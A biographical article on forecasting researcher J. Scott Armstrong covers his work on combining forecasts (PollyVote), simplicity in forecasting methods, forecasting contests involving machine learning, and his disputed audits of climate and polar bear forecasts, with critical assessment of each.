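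For the same eight conflicts, experts using unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time, about the same as Green's students. With structured analogies they were right 46 percent of the time. The figure rose to 60 percent for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. These experts may have been better forecasters to begin with, so the method may not account for the whole difference. But the result suggests that experts can supply relevant cases even when their own predictions are poor, a use for expertise that the seer-sucker theory left out.

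Dan Lovallo and colleagues later used a similar procedure to predict the box office revenue of 19 unreleased movies. The forecasts' errors were less than half those of two regression models, one simple and one complex.

### PollyVote

In 2004, Armstrong and the political scientists Alfred Cuzán and Randy Jones founded PollyVote to predict US presidential elections. It was his most public test of combining forecasts. Andreas Graefe, a German management scholar, joined later and now publishes its forecasts.

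Suppose that one forecast gives a candidate 54 percent of the vote and another gives 49 percent, and the candidate gets 51. The forecasts miss by 3 and 2 points, or 2.5 on average. Their mean is 51.5, which misses by only 0.5, because one forecast was too high and the other too low. If the forecasts had been 54 and 52, their average error would have been 2. Their mean, 53, also misses by 2, so averaging brings no such gain. If e₁ and e₂ are the two errors, with a plus sign for a forecast that is too high and a minus sign for one that is too low, then

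|e₁ + e₂| ÷ 2 ≤ (|e₁| + |e₂|) ÷ 2

The left side is the error of the mean forecast, and the right side is the average error of the two forecasts. They are equal when both forecasts miss in the same direction. The error of the mean is therefore never larger than the average error, though it can be larger than the error of the better forecast. Averaging helps most when the forecasts use different methods and information, because they are then less likely to share a mistake.

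PollyVote originally drew on polls, prediction markets (where people bet on the outcome), experts and quantitative models. It averages the forecasts within each group and then averages the groups, so that twenty polls do not count for more than two markets. The project's members wrote in *Combining forecasts* (2014) that they weighted the methods equally because they had no strong evidence about which would be most accurate. They also cited Robert Clemen's 1989 review of more than two hundred papers, which concluded that equal weights are hard to beat.

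PollyVote's early results were good. Its final forecast was off by 0.3 percentage points in 2004, 0.7 in 2008 and 0.9 in 2012, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia's article on the project. In 2016 PollyVote gave Hillary Clinton 52.5 percent of the vote for the two main parties. She received 51.1 percent, according to the totals in the American Presidency Project's *Real Clear Politics Average Accuracy Record*, so the error was 1.4 points. PollyVote also predicted that she would win the Electoral College by 323 votes to 215, but she lost it.

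Graefe (2023), in *Embrace the differences*, calculated that the project's combined forecast had an average error of 0.8 points over the last 100 days of the five campaigns from 2004 to 2020, lower than that of any single component. The project revised its method before the 2020 election and Graefe applied the new version to the earlier elections, so part of this record is a reconstruction. The revised method averages polls, models, simple rules such as an even split of the vote, and "expectations", which include forecasts by experts, bettors and ordinary citizens.

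In October 2024, *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Graefe, 2024) predicted that Kamala Harris would get 50.8 percent of the two-party vote. She got 49.19 percent, according to East Carolina University's *Dr. Lockerbie’s 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*.

| Forecast | Harris's share | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | 51.5% | 2.3 |
| Expectations | 51.2% | 2.0 |
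| Models | 50.4% | 1.2 |
| Simple rules | 49.9% | 0.7 |
| PollyVote | 50.8% | 1.6 |

All four components were too high, so PollyVote's combined forecast missed by about as much as they did on average, as with the forecasts of 54 and 52. Public polls were more accurate in 2024 than in 2016 and 2020, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Task Force on 2024 Pre Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025), so an unusually bad year for polling does not explain the error.

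Some of the individual forecasts in the average did much better. Surveys that ask citizens who they expect to win pointed to 49.5 percent. They had also been PollyVote's most accurate component from 2004 to 2020, so past accuracy would have been a good guide here. Graefe had noticed the disagreement and wrote that the polls might be overestimating Harris. PsyPost's *A predictive model based on voter expectations explains the 2024 popular vote* reported that his own model, which uses voters' opinions of the candidates' leadership and ability to handle issues, gave her 49.8 percent on the eve of the election. But the individual models ranged from 47.2 to 53.3 percent, so someone who picked one of them could easily have done worse than the average.

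PollyVote's account of its own work, *Evidence-based election forecasting since 2004*, covers presidential elections in the United States and France and federal elections in Germany, but no US midterms. For the 2026 midterms, the election site FiftyPlusOne also combined several models, but it used a statistical procedure that estimated the weights from each model's uncertainty instead of weighting the models equally. This could improve on equal weights if the uncertainty is estimated well, but there are few past elections to estimate it from.

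### The Golden Rule and the case for simplicity

In 2015 Armstrong, Green and Graefe tried to reduce the principles to one, the Golden Rule of Forecasting, which holds that forecasts should be consistent with cumulative knowledge about the situation and about forecasting methods. They called this being conservative, and deduced 28 guidelines from it. Under these guidelines, forecasters should, for instance, damp a trend when the known causes push the other way, combine forecasts from different methods, and avoid adjusting a forecast by unaided judgment.

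They found 105 papers with relevant comparisons and counted 102 of them as support. On average, violating a typical guideline increased error by more than 40 percent. Armstrong wrote that the paper went through 468 revisions.

The *Journal of Business Research* published the article with commentaries. Robert Fildes and Fotios Petropoulos accepted the main ideas but objected to applying the rule automatically. They gave two counterexamples, one using a regression model, in which following it made forecasts less accurate. Emre Soyer and Robin Hogarth questioned the rule's scope and how well it would work for highly improbable events. Green, Armstrong and Graefe replied that the rule applied to every forecasting problem and that their critics had not challenged its logic or evidence. This doesn't answer the counterexamples, because an average over many studies can show that a rule usually helps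 but not that it always does.

In a companion article, Green and Armstrong reviewed studies that compared simple and complex methods. They called a method simple if decision makers could easily understand it, including the knowledge and relationships it used. They found 97 comparisons in 32 papers, and none of the papers favored complexity on balance. In the 25 papers that reported numerical results, complexity increased error by 27 percent on average. They suggested that complex methods remained popular because journals reward them, forecasters can use them to support what a client already wants to do, and clients find them reassuring.

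The definition leaves room for judgment about what counts as simple. Many managers would struggle to understand rule-based forecasting, which has 99 rules. The average also depends on which complex methods researchers had tried by 2015 and how much data they had.

### Machine learning

Armstrong and Green concluded from this work that multiple regression, data mining and neural networks (models that learn patterns through many layers of adjustable weights) were "unsuited for forecasting". They preferred what they called knowledge models. In these, the forecaster lists every variable that earlier research has found to matter and decides the direction of its effect and its weight in advance, so the model does not depend on patterns in a small set of data. Armstrong reported that one such model for US elections, which gave equal weight to 24 variables from eight econometric models, reduced error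 by 43 percent.

Makridakis's later contests tested the advice against machine learning. The M4 contest of 2018 used 100,000 time series. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a method that combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. His forecasts were almost 10 percent more accurate than a benchmark that averaged three kinds of exponential smoothing. But the six entries that used only machine learning all did worse than the benchmark.

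The method that came second, FFORMA, resembles rule-based forecasting, except that a machine learning program finds the weights from the features of each series. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, also applied it to the series from the first M-Competition, and it beat the other methods they tried on every measure. A plain average of exponential smoothing and Box–Jenkins forecasts did almost as well on one measure and was easier and faster to compute. They concluded that later evidence still supported combining forecasts but had overturned Armstrong's low opinion of neural networks, which could forecast well given enormous collections of data.

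The M5 contest of 2020 was worse for Armstrong's position. Contestants forecast the daily sales of thousands of Walmart products, and could use prices and holidays as well as past sales. The winner averaged several machine learning models with equal weights and had an error about 22 percent lower than that of the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. Yet more than 90 percent of the teams would have done better using this simple benchmark.

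Pretrained models remove some of that difficulty. They learn from a huge number of series in advance and can then forecast a new one without further training. Abdul Fatir Ansari and colleagues at Amazon released one, Chronos-2, in October 2025. On fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks, it and several rivals were more accurate than exponential smoothing, Box–Jenkins and an average of such statistical methods. A fair comparison is harder than it was in Makridakis's contests, because some of the test series may have been in a pretrained model's training data. Even so, these results and those of the M5 contest contradict Armstrong's blanket advice against machine learning. His advice is easier to defend for problems such as presidential elections, where a forecaster has only a few dozen past cases and a good deal of other knowledge.

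## Climate disputes and the last book, 2007 to 2023

In 2007 Armstrong and Green applied the forecasting audit to the forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They concluded in *Global Warming* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) that these forecasts were scientists' opinions in mathematical form, and wrote that they could find no scientific forecast of global warming.

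### The audit of the climate panel

Green and Armstrong first asked 240 experts, most of them IPCC authors or reviewers, for the most credible forecasts of global temperature over the rest of the century. Only 51 gave useful replies. Of the 42 who named a credible source, 30 named the IPCC's report. They chose to audit its Chapter 8, which evaluates the climate models, although the forecasts appear in Chapter 10.

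Each man read the chapter, then spent about an hour rating it alone. The scale ran from −2 for violating a principle to +2 for following it, and their average ratings were −1.37 and −1.35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a single set of ratings. Of the 140 principles then on the checklist, they judged 13 irrelevant and found too little information to rate another 38. The chapter violated 72 of the remaining 89, 60 of them clearly.

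They thought four violations were serious enough to invalidate the forecasts. The IPCC, they said, had not shown that anyone could forecast temperature better than the no-change forecast, and it used complex models despite great uncertainty. They also said it relied on how well the models fitted past data and did not report how accurately the models predicted data not used to fit them.

The total of 72 exaggerates the case because many principles overlap. The chapter lost points separately for failing to compare reasonable methods, compare track records, examine alternative methods and compare forecasts from different methods. It also lost points for lacking a cost-benefit analysis, which nobody would expect in a chapter about climate models. The auditors themselves said that only 31 of the 140 principles had strong empirical support. Their close agreement is not very reassuring, since both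 had helped develop the audit software. They invited others to repeat the audit, but nobody had done so by the time they published.

Climate scientists objected that the auditors had misunderstood the models. A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how heat, air and water move between them. Modelers have to use judgment to approximate processes too small for the boxes, such as cloud formation. Green and Armstrong pointed out that the models would all give the same answer if they contained only physics. *Forecasting global climate change*, a 2015 paper, similarly argued that modelers write code to represent the judgments of the scientists the IPCC engages. But these judgments mostly affect how much warming a model predicts, while the warming effect of carbon dioxide follows from physics.

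In *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007), Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeler at NASA, answered the charge that nobody had tested the models on new data. He cited simulations of ancient climates and an advance forecast of the effects of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. He added that the models do not derive their projections from the history of temperatures, so holding back part of that history would not test them as the auditors supposed. The simulations and the Pinatubo forecast are the best answer to the audit. Armstrong's evidence against experts came from people using unaided judgment, and a model that has predicted the effects of an eruption has a better record than those people do.

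Schmidt also mocked the method by rating the auditors on six principles of his own, including humility and talking to people in the field. He announced an average of −1.66, but his scores average −1.33, almost the same as the auditors' ratings of the IPCC. His complaint that they had talked to no climate modelers was harsh, since they had surveyed many IPCC authors. In the published paper, they also thanked Kevin Trenberth, a lead author of the IPCC report, for suggestions.

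Trenberth objected that the IPCC makes no predictions, only "what if" projections for different levels of emissions. Green and Armstrong replied that Chapter 8 used "forecast" and related words 37 times and "predict" and related words 90 times. Armstrong added in The Washington Times (2013) that people use the projections as forecasts whatever the IPCC calls them. He was right that a projection can be tested like any other forecast once its assumptions about emissions are known.

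In *Scientific Forecasts, Not Scenarios, For Climate Policy*, Armstrong asked readers whether they would board a plane whose pilot had violated 80 percent of the preflight checklist. The comparison assumes that his forecasting principles suit climate forecasting, which his critics denied.

Other forecasters took up the more useful part of the criticism. Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, complained that their field had largely ignored the controversy, and applied forecasting principles to climate models. Lancaster University, where both men worked, reported that current models had not demonstrated the accuracy that policymakers needed for forecasts 10 and 20 years ahead. The climate scientist Noel Keenlyside welcomed the study and agreed that researchers had judged climate models by how well they reproduced the climate rather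 than how well they predicted it.

### Polar bears

In September 2007 the state of Alaska hired Armstrong and his colleagues to assess forecasts about polar bears. The US government was deciding whether to list the bear as a threatened species, and the US Geological Survey had produced nine reports to inform the decision. Alaska opposed the listing, which could restrict oil and gas development. Armstrong and his colleagues received $9,998, disclosed the payment and continued the work without funding.

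In *Polar Bear Population Forecasts* (2008), Armstrong, Green and Willie Soon, an astrophysicist at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, audited the two reports they considered most relevant. Steven Amstrup led the report on polar bears worldwide, and Christine Hunter led the one on bears in the southern Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and Canada.

| Rating | Amstrup's report | Hunter's report |
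|---|---|---|
| Violated | 41 | 61 |
| Apparently violated | 32 | 19 |
| Too little information | 26 | 15 |
| Properly applied | 17 | 10 |
| Relevant principles | 116 | 105 |

The auditors objected that Amstrup's team had relied on a single expert's judgment, which it turned into a network of probabilities. They also pointed out that the report's summary predicted the loss of two-thirds of the world's polar bears by mid-century, while a simpler model in it predicted a decline of only 17 percent. They criticized Hunter's team for estimating how ice affects the bears' survival from just five years of data. The auditors expected the population to grow modestly for a while, because hunting restrictions had helped it recover, and recommended assuming no trend in the long run.

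Armstrong presented the criticisms at a US Senate hearing on January 30, 2008. The government still listed the polar bear as threatened that May. The audit appeared in the journal *Interfaces* that autumn, with three commentaries.

One commentator, Paul Goodwin, a management scholar at the University of Bath, noted that 31 of the 40 experts behind the forecasting principles worked mainly in business or economic forecasting and none specialized in natural science. But he found no fundamental difference between forecasting in business or economics and in natural science, and he considered the criticism of the reports compelling. He disagreed about its implications. He argued that even if the best single forecast is no change in the polar bear population, great uncertainty leaves some chance of a steep decline. Few people would accept a nuclear plant near their town with a 1 in 1,000 chance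 of a meltdown over 20 years, and society might feel the same about losing the polar bear.

James Cochran, another commentator, asked whether studies behind other listing decisions had followed the principles any better. He also argued that being conservative could mean protecting the bears' habitat. The auditors replied that their principle referred to forecasting small changes, and that governments should avoid major policy changes when uncertainty is high. Their reply does not answer Goodwin, because keeping the existing policy also has risks.

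Amstrup, Caswell and colleagues (2009), in *Rebuttal of "Polar Bear Population Forecasts"*, called every claim in the audit mistaken or misleading. They defended the climate models and the independence of their research, and said the principles were too ambiguous and subjective for auditing science. A news release from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, *Polar Bear-Climate Connection Supported by New Study* (2009), pointed out that the audit team included no biologists or climate scientists. The charge of subjectivity has merit, since the auditors admitted that many of their ratings were subjective. But five years of data is very little for estimating how a population responds to ice, as Goodwin recognized. The biologists had also missed an early chance to correct errors when Amstrup declined to comment on a draft in November 2007.

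Jeffrey Bromaghin and colleagues later estimated that the southern Beaufort Sea population, the one in Hunter's report, fell by 25 to 50 percent in the mid-2000s, to about 900 bears in 2010. That contradicts the auditors' expectation of modest growth, at least in that region. Scientists put the world total at about 26,000 in 2015, but the estimate is too rough to show whether the total has risen or fallen. It is too early to judge the forecast of a two-thirds loss, which extends to mid-century.

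### A no-change forecast for the climate

After criticizing other people's forecasts, Green, Armstrong and Soon made their own in *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making* (2009). They predicted that global temperature in every remaining year of the century would be within 0.5°C of its 2008 level.

Armstrong, Kesten Green and Willie Soon tested the no-change forecast on the British Met Office's global temperatures from 1850 to 2007. They used each year's temperature as the forecast for every later year, up to 100 years ahead, which gave them 10,750 forecasts. The average error was 0.18°C at 20 years and 0.24°C at 50 years. They concluded that even a perfect forecast would hardly help policymakers, because the no-change forecast's errors were already so small.

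They also compared the no-change forecast with the IPCC's 1992 projection of 0.03°C of warming a year. They divided the sum of the projection's errors by the sum of the no-change forecast's errors, a cumulative form of the relative absolute error. A result below 1 means the IPCC's projection had the smaller total error. In the "rolling" tests, they made a new set of forecasts from each successive year.

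| Period and method | Temperature record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–2008, forecasts from 1991 only | Surface | 0.98 |
| 1992–2008, forecasts from 1991 only | Satellite | 1.82 |
| 1992–2008, rolling | Surface | 0.84 |
| 1992–2008, rolling | Satellite | 0.95 |
| 1851–1975, rolling | Surface | 7.67 |

The last result comes from applying the IPCC's rate to a period for which the IPCC never intended it, so it is less damaging to the IPCC than it looks. Carbon dioxide rose by about 45 parts per million between 1850 and 1975, and has risen by about twice as much in the half century since. The authors justified the test by supposing that someone in 1850 had noticed industrialization and predicted the same rate of warming. In the rolling tests for the years after the IPCC made its projection, the projection did slightly better.

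The no-change forecast also fits poorly with Armstrong's other work. Rule-based forecasting and the Golden Rule require forecasters to take known causes into account. The authors considered the causes of climate change too uncertain to use. They pointed to 800,000 years of Antarctic temperatures, which show large, irregular changes and no obvious trend. But the lack of a trend in the distant past is little evidence about a period when carbon dioxide is rising quickly.

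The forecast failed early. In NASA's surface record, 2023, 2024 and 2025 were each more than 0.5°C warmer than 2008, and 2024 was about 0.7°C warmer.

Armstrong and his coauthors continued to oppose climate regulation. In *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the alarm needed support from three scientific forecasts. These would have to show that temperatures would rise substantially without regulation, that the rise would cause serious net harm, and that regulations would do more good than the alternatives, including doing nothing. They again concluded in a later unpublished paper, *Evidence-based Forecasting for Climate Change*, that predictions of dangerous warming did not meet the standards of evidence-based forecasting.

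### The challenge to Al Gore

Armstrong offered Gore a bet in June 2007. Each would put $10,000 in escrow, and the more accurate forecast of global temperatures over ten years would win. Armstrong modeled the offer on a bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, which Simon won in 1990 when five metals had become cheaper over ten years. Gore declined, saying he did not gamble.

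Armstrong tracked the results anyway. He forecast that temperatures would stay at their 2007 level. Gore had not supplied a forecast, so Armstrong assigned him the warming rate of 0.03°C a year that the IPCC had projected in 1992. He added up each side's errors from 2008 to 2017, using satellite measurements from the University of Alabama in Huntsville. When the ten years ended, he said he would have won.

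Armstrong would have won by that rule. In the satellite record, 2008, 2011 and 2012 were clearly cooler than 2007, which counted heavily against a forecast of steady warming. But 2016 and 2017 were much warmer, and in both years the trend assigned to Gore was closer to the recorded temperature than Armstrong's forecast was.

Schmidt had called the challenge "essentially a bet on year to year weather noise", and a calculation shows why. The two forecasts differed by only 0.03°C in the first year and 0.3°C in the tenth, while natural fluctuations can move the satellite average by a few tenths of a degree from one year to the next. If the world warms by exactly 0.02°C a year and the starting year lies on this trend, the no-change forecast's errors over ten years total 1.10°C and the errors of the trend assigned to Gore total 0.55°C, so Gore wins. If the starting year is 0.05°C above the trend,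 the totals are 0.68°C and 1.05°C, and Armstrong wins although the world has warmed at the same rate.

Armstrong had himself warned in his 2009 paper that validating long-term climate forecasts takes much longer than the 17 years from 1992 to 2008. By 2024 the satellite average was more than 0.7°C above its 2007 level. The trend assigned to Gore implied a rise of 0.5°C by then, and Armstrong's forecast implied none. The assigned trend was also faster than the long-run warming in either the satellite or the surface record, so beating it over ten years was not evidence that warming had stopped.

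According to Green, Armstrong lost consulting jobs because of his climate work, and journals rejected his papers. In 2017 the Heartland Institute, a conservative and libertarian think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, gave him a lifetime achievement award in climate science.

### *The Scientific Method*

Armstrong had come to distrust government intervention more generally. He had argued that legally required disclaimers in advertising can be useless or even harmful. In 2016 he and Green founded the Iron Law of Regulation website, which, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac, summarizes experimental evidence on how regulations affect the general welfare.

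His last book, *The Scientific Method* (2022), written with Green, extended the idea of a checklist from forecasting to all of science. Under its eight criteria, scientists should study important problems, build on earlier knowledge, design studies objectively and disclose everything another researcher would need. They should also use valid data, simple and valid methods and experimental evidence, and draw conclusions that follow logically. The two had concluded in earlier work that most published papers did not follow basic guidelines of this kind.

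The book's main target was advocacy research, meaning one-sided support for a favored hypothesis. Armstrong had already opposed this practice as a journal editor. His climate work did not fully meet his own demand that researchers test reasonable alternatives, because the 2009 paper compared a forecast of no change with only one rate of warming and left out slower rates and models based on carbon dioxide.

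Armstrong and Green also opposed government funding of science because they thought it rewards research that suits political aims. Terence Kealey, a biochemist who has long argued that science does not need public money, wrote the book's afterword, and Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote the foreword. Funding can bias research, but private sponsors also have interests. Governments don't all want the same result either, as Armstrong knew from the polar bear audit, which he had begun for one government to criticize reports by another.

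### Death and tributes

Armstrong died on September 28, 2023, at 86. Nancy Rothbard, Wharton's deputy dean, called him one of the best-known academics of his time and said he would be remembered for his many scientific contributions. The Almanac also noted that in 2017 the Social Science Research Network, an online archive of papers, ranked him in the top 0.1 percent of about 330,000 researchers for his impact on other researchers. Collopy and Fildes wrote his obituary for the *International Journal of Forecasting*, and Green, Graefe and the marketing scholar Arch Woodside wrote tributes for *Foresight*.
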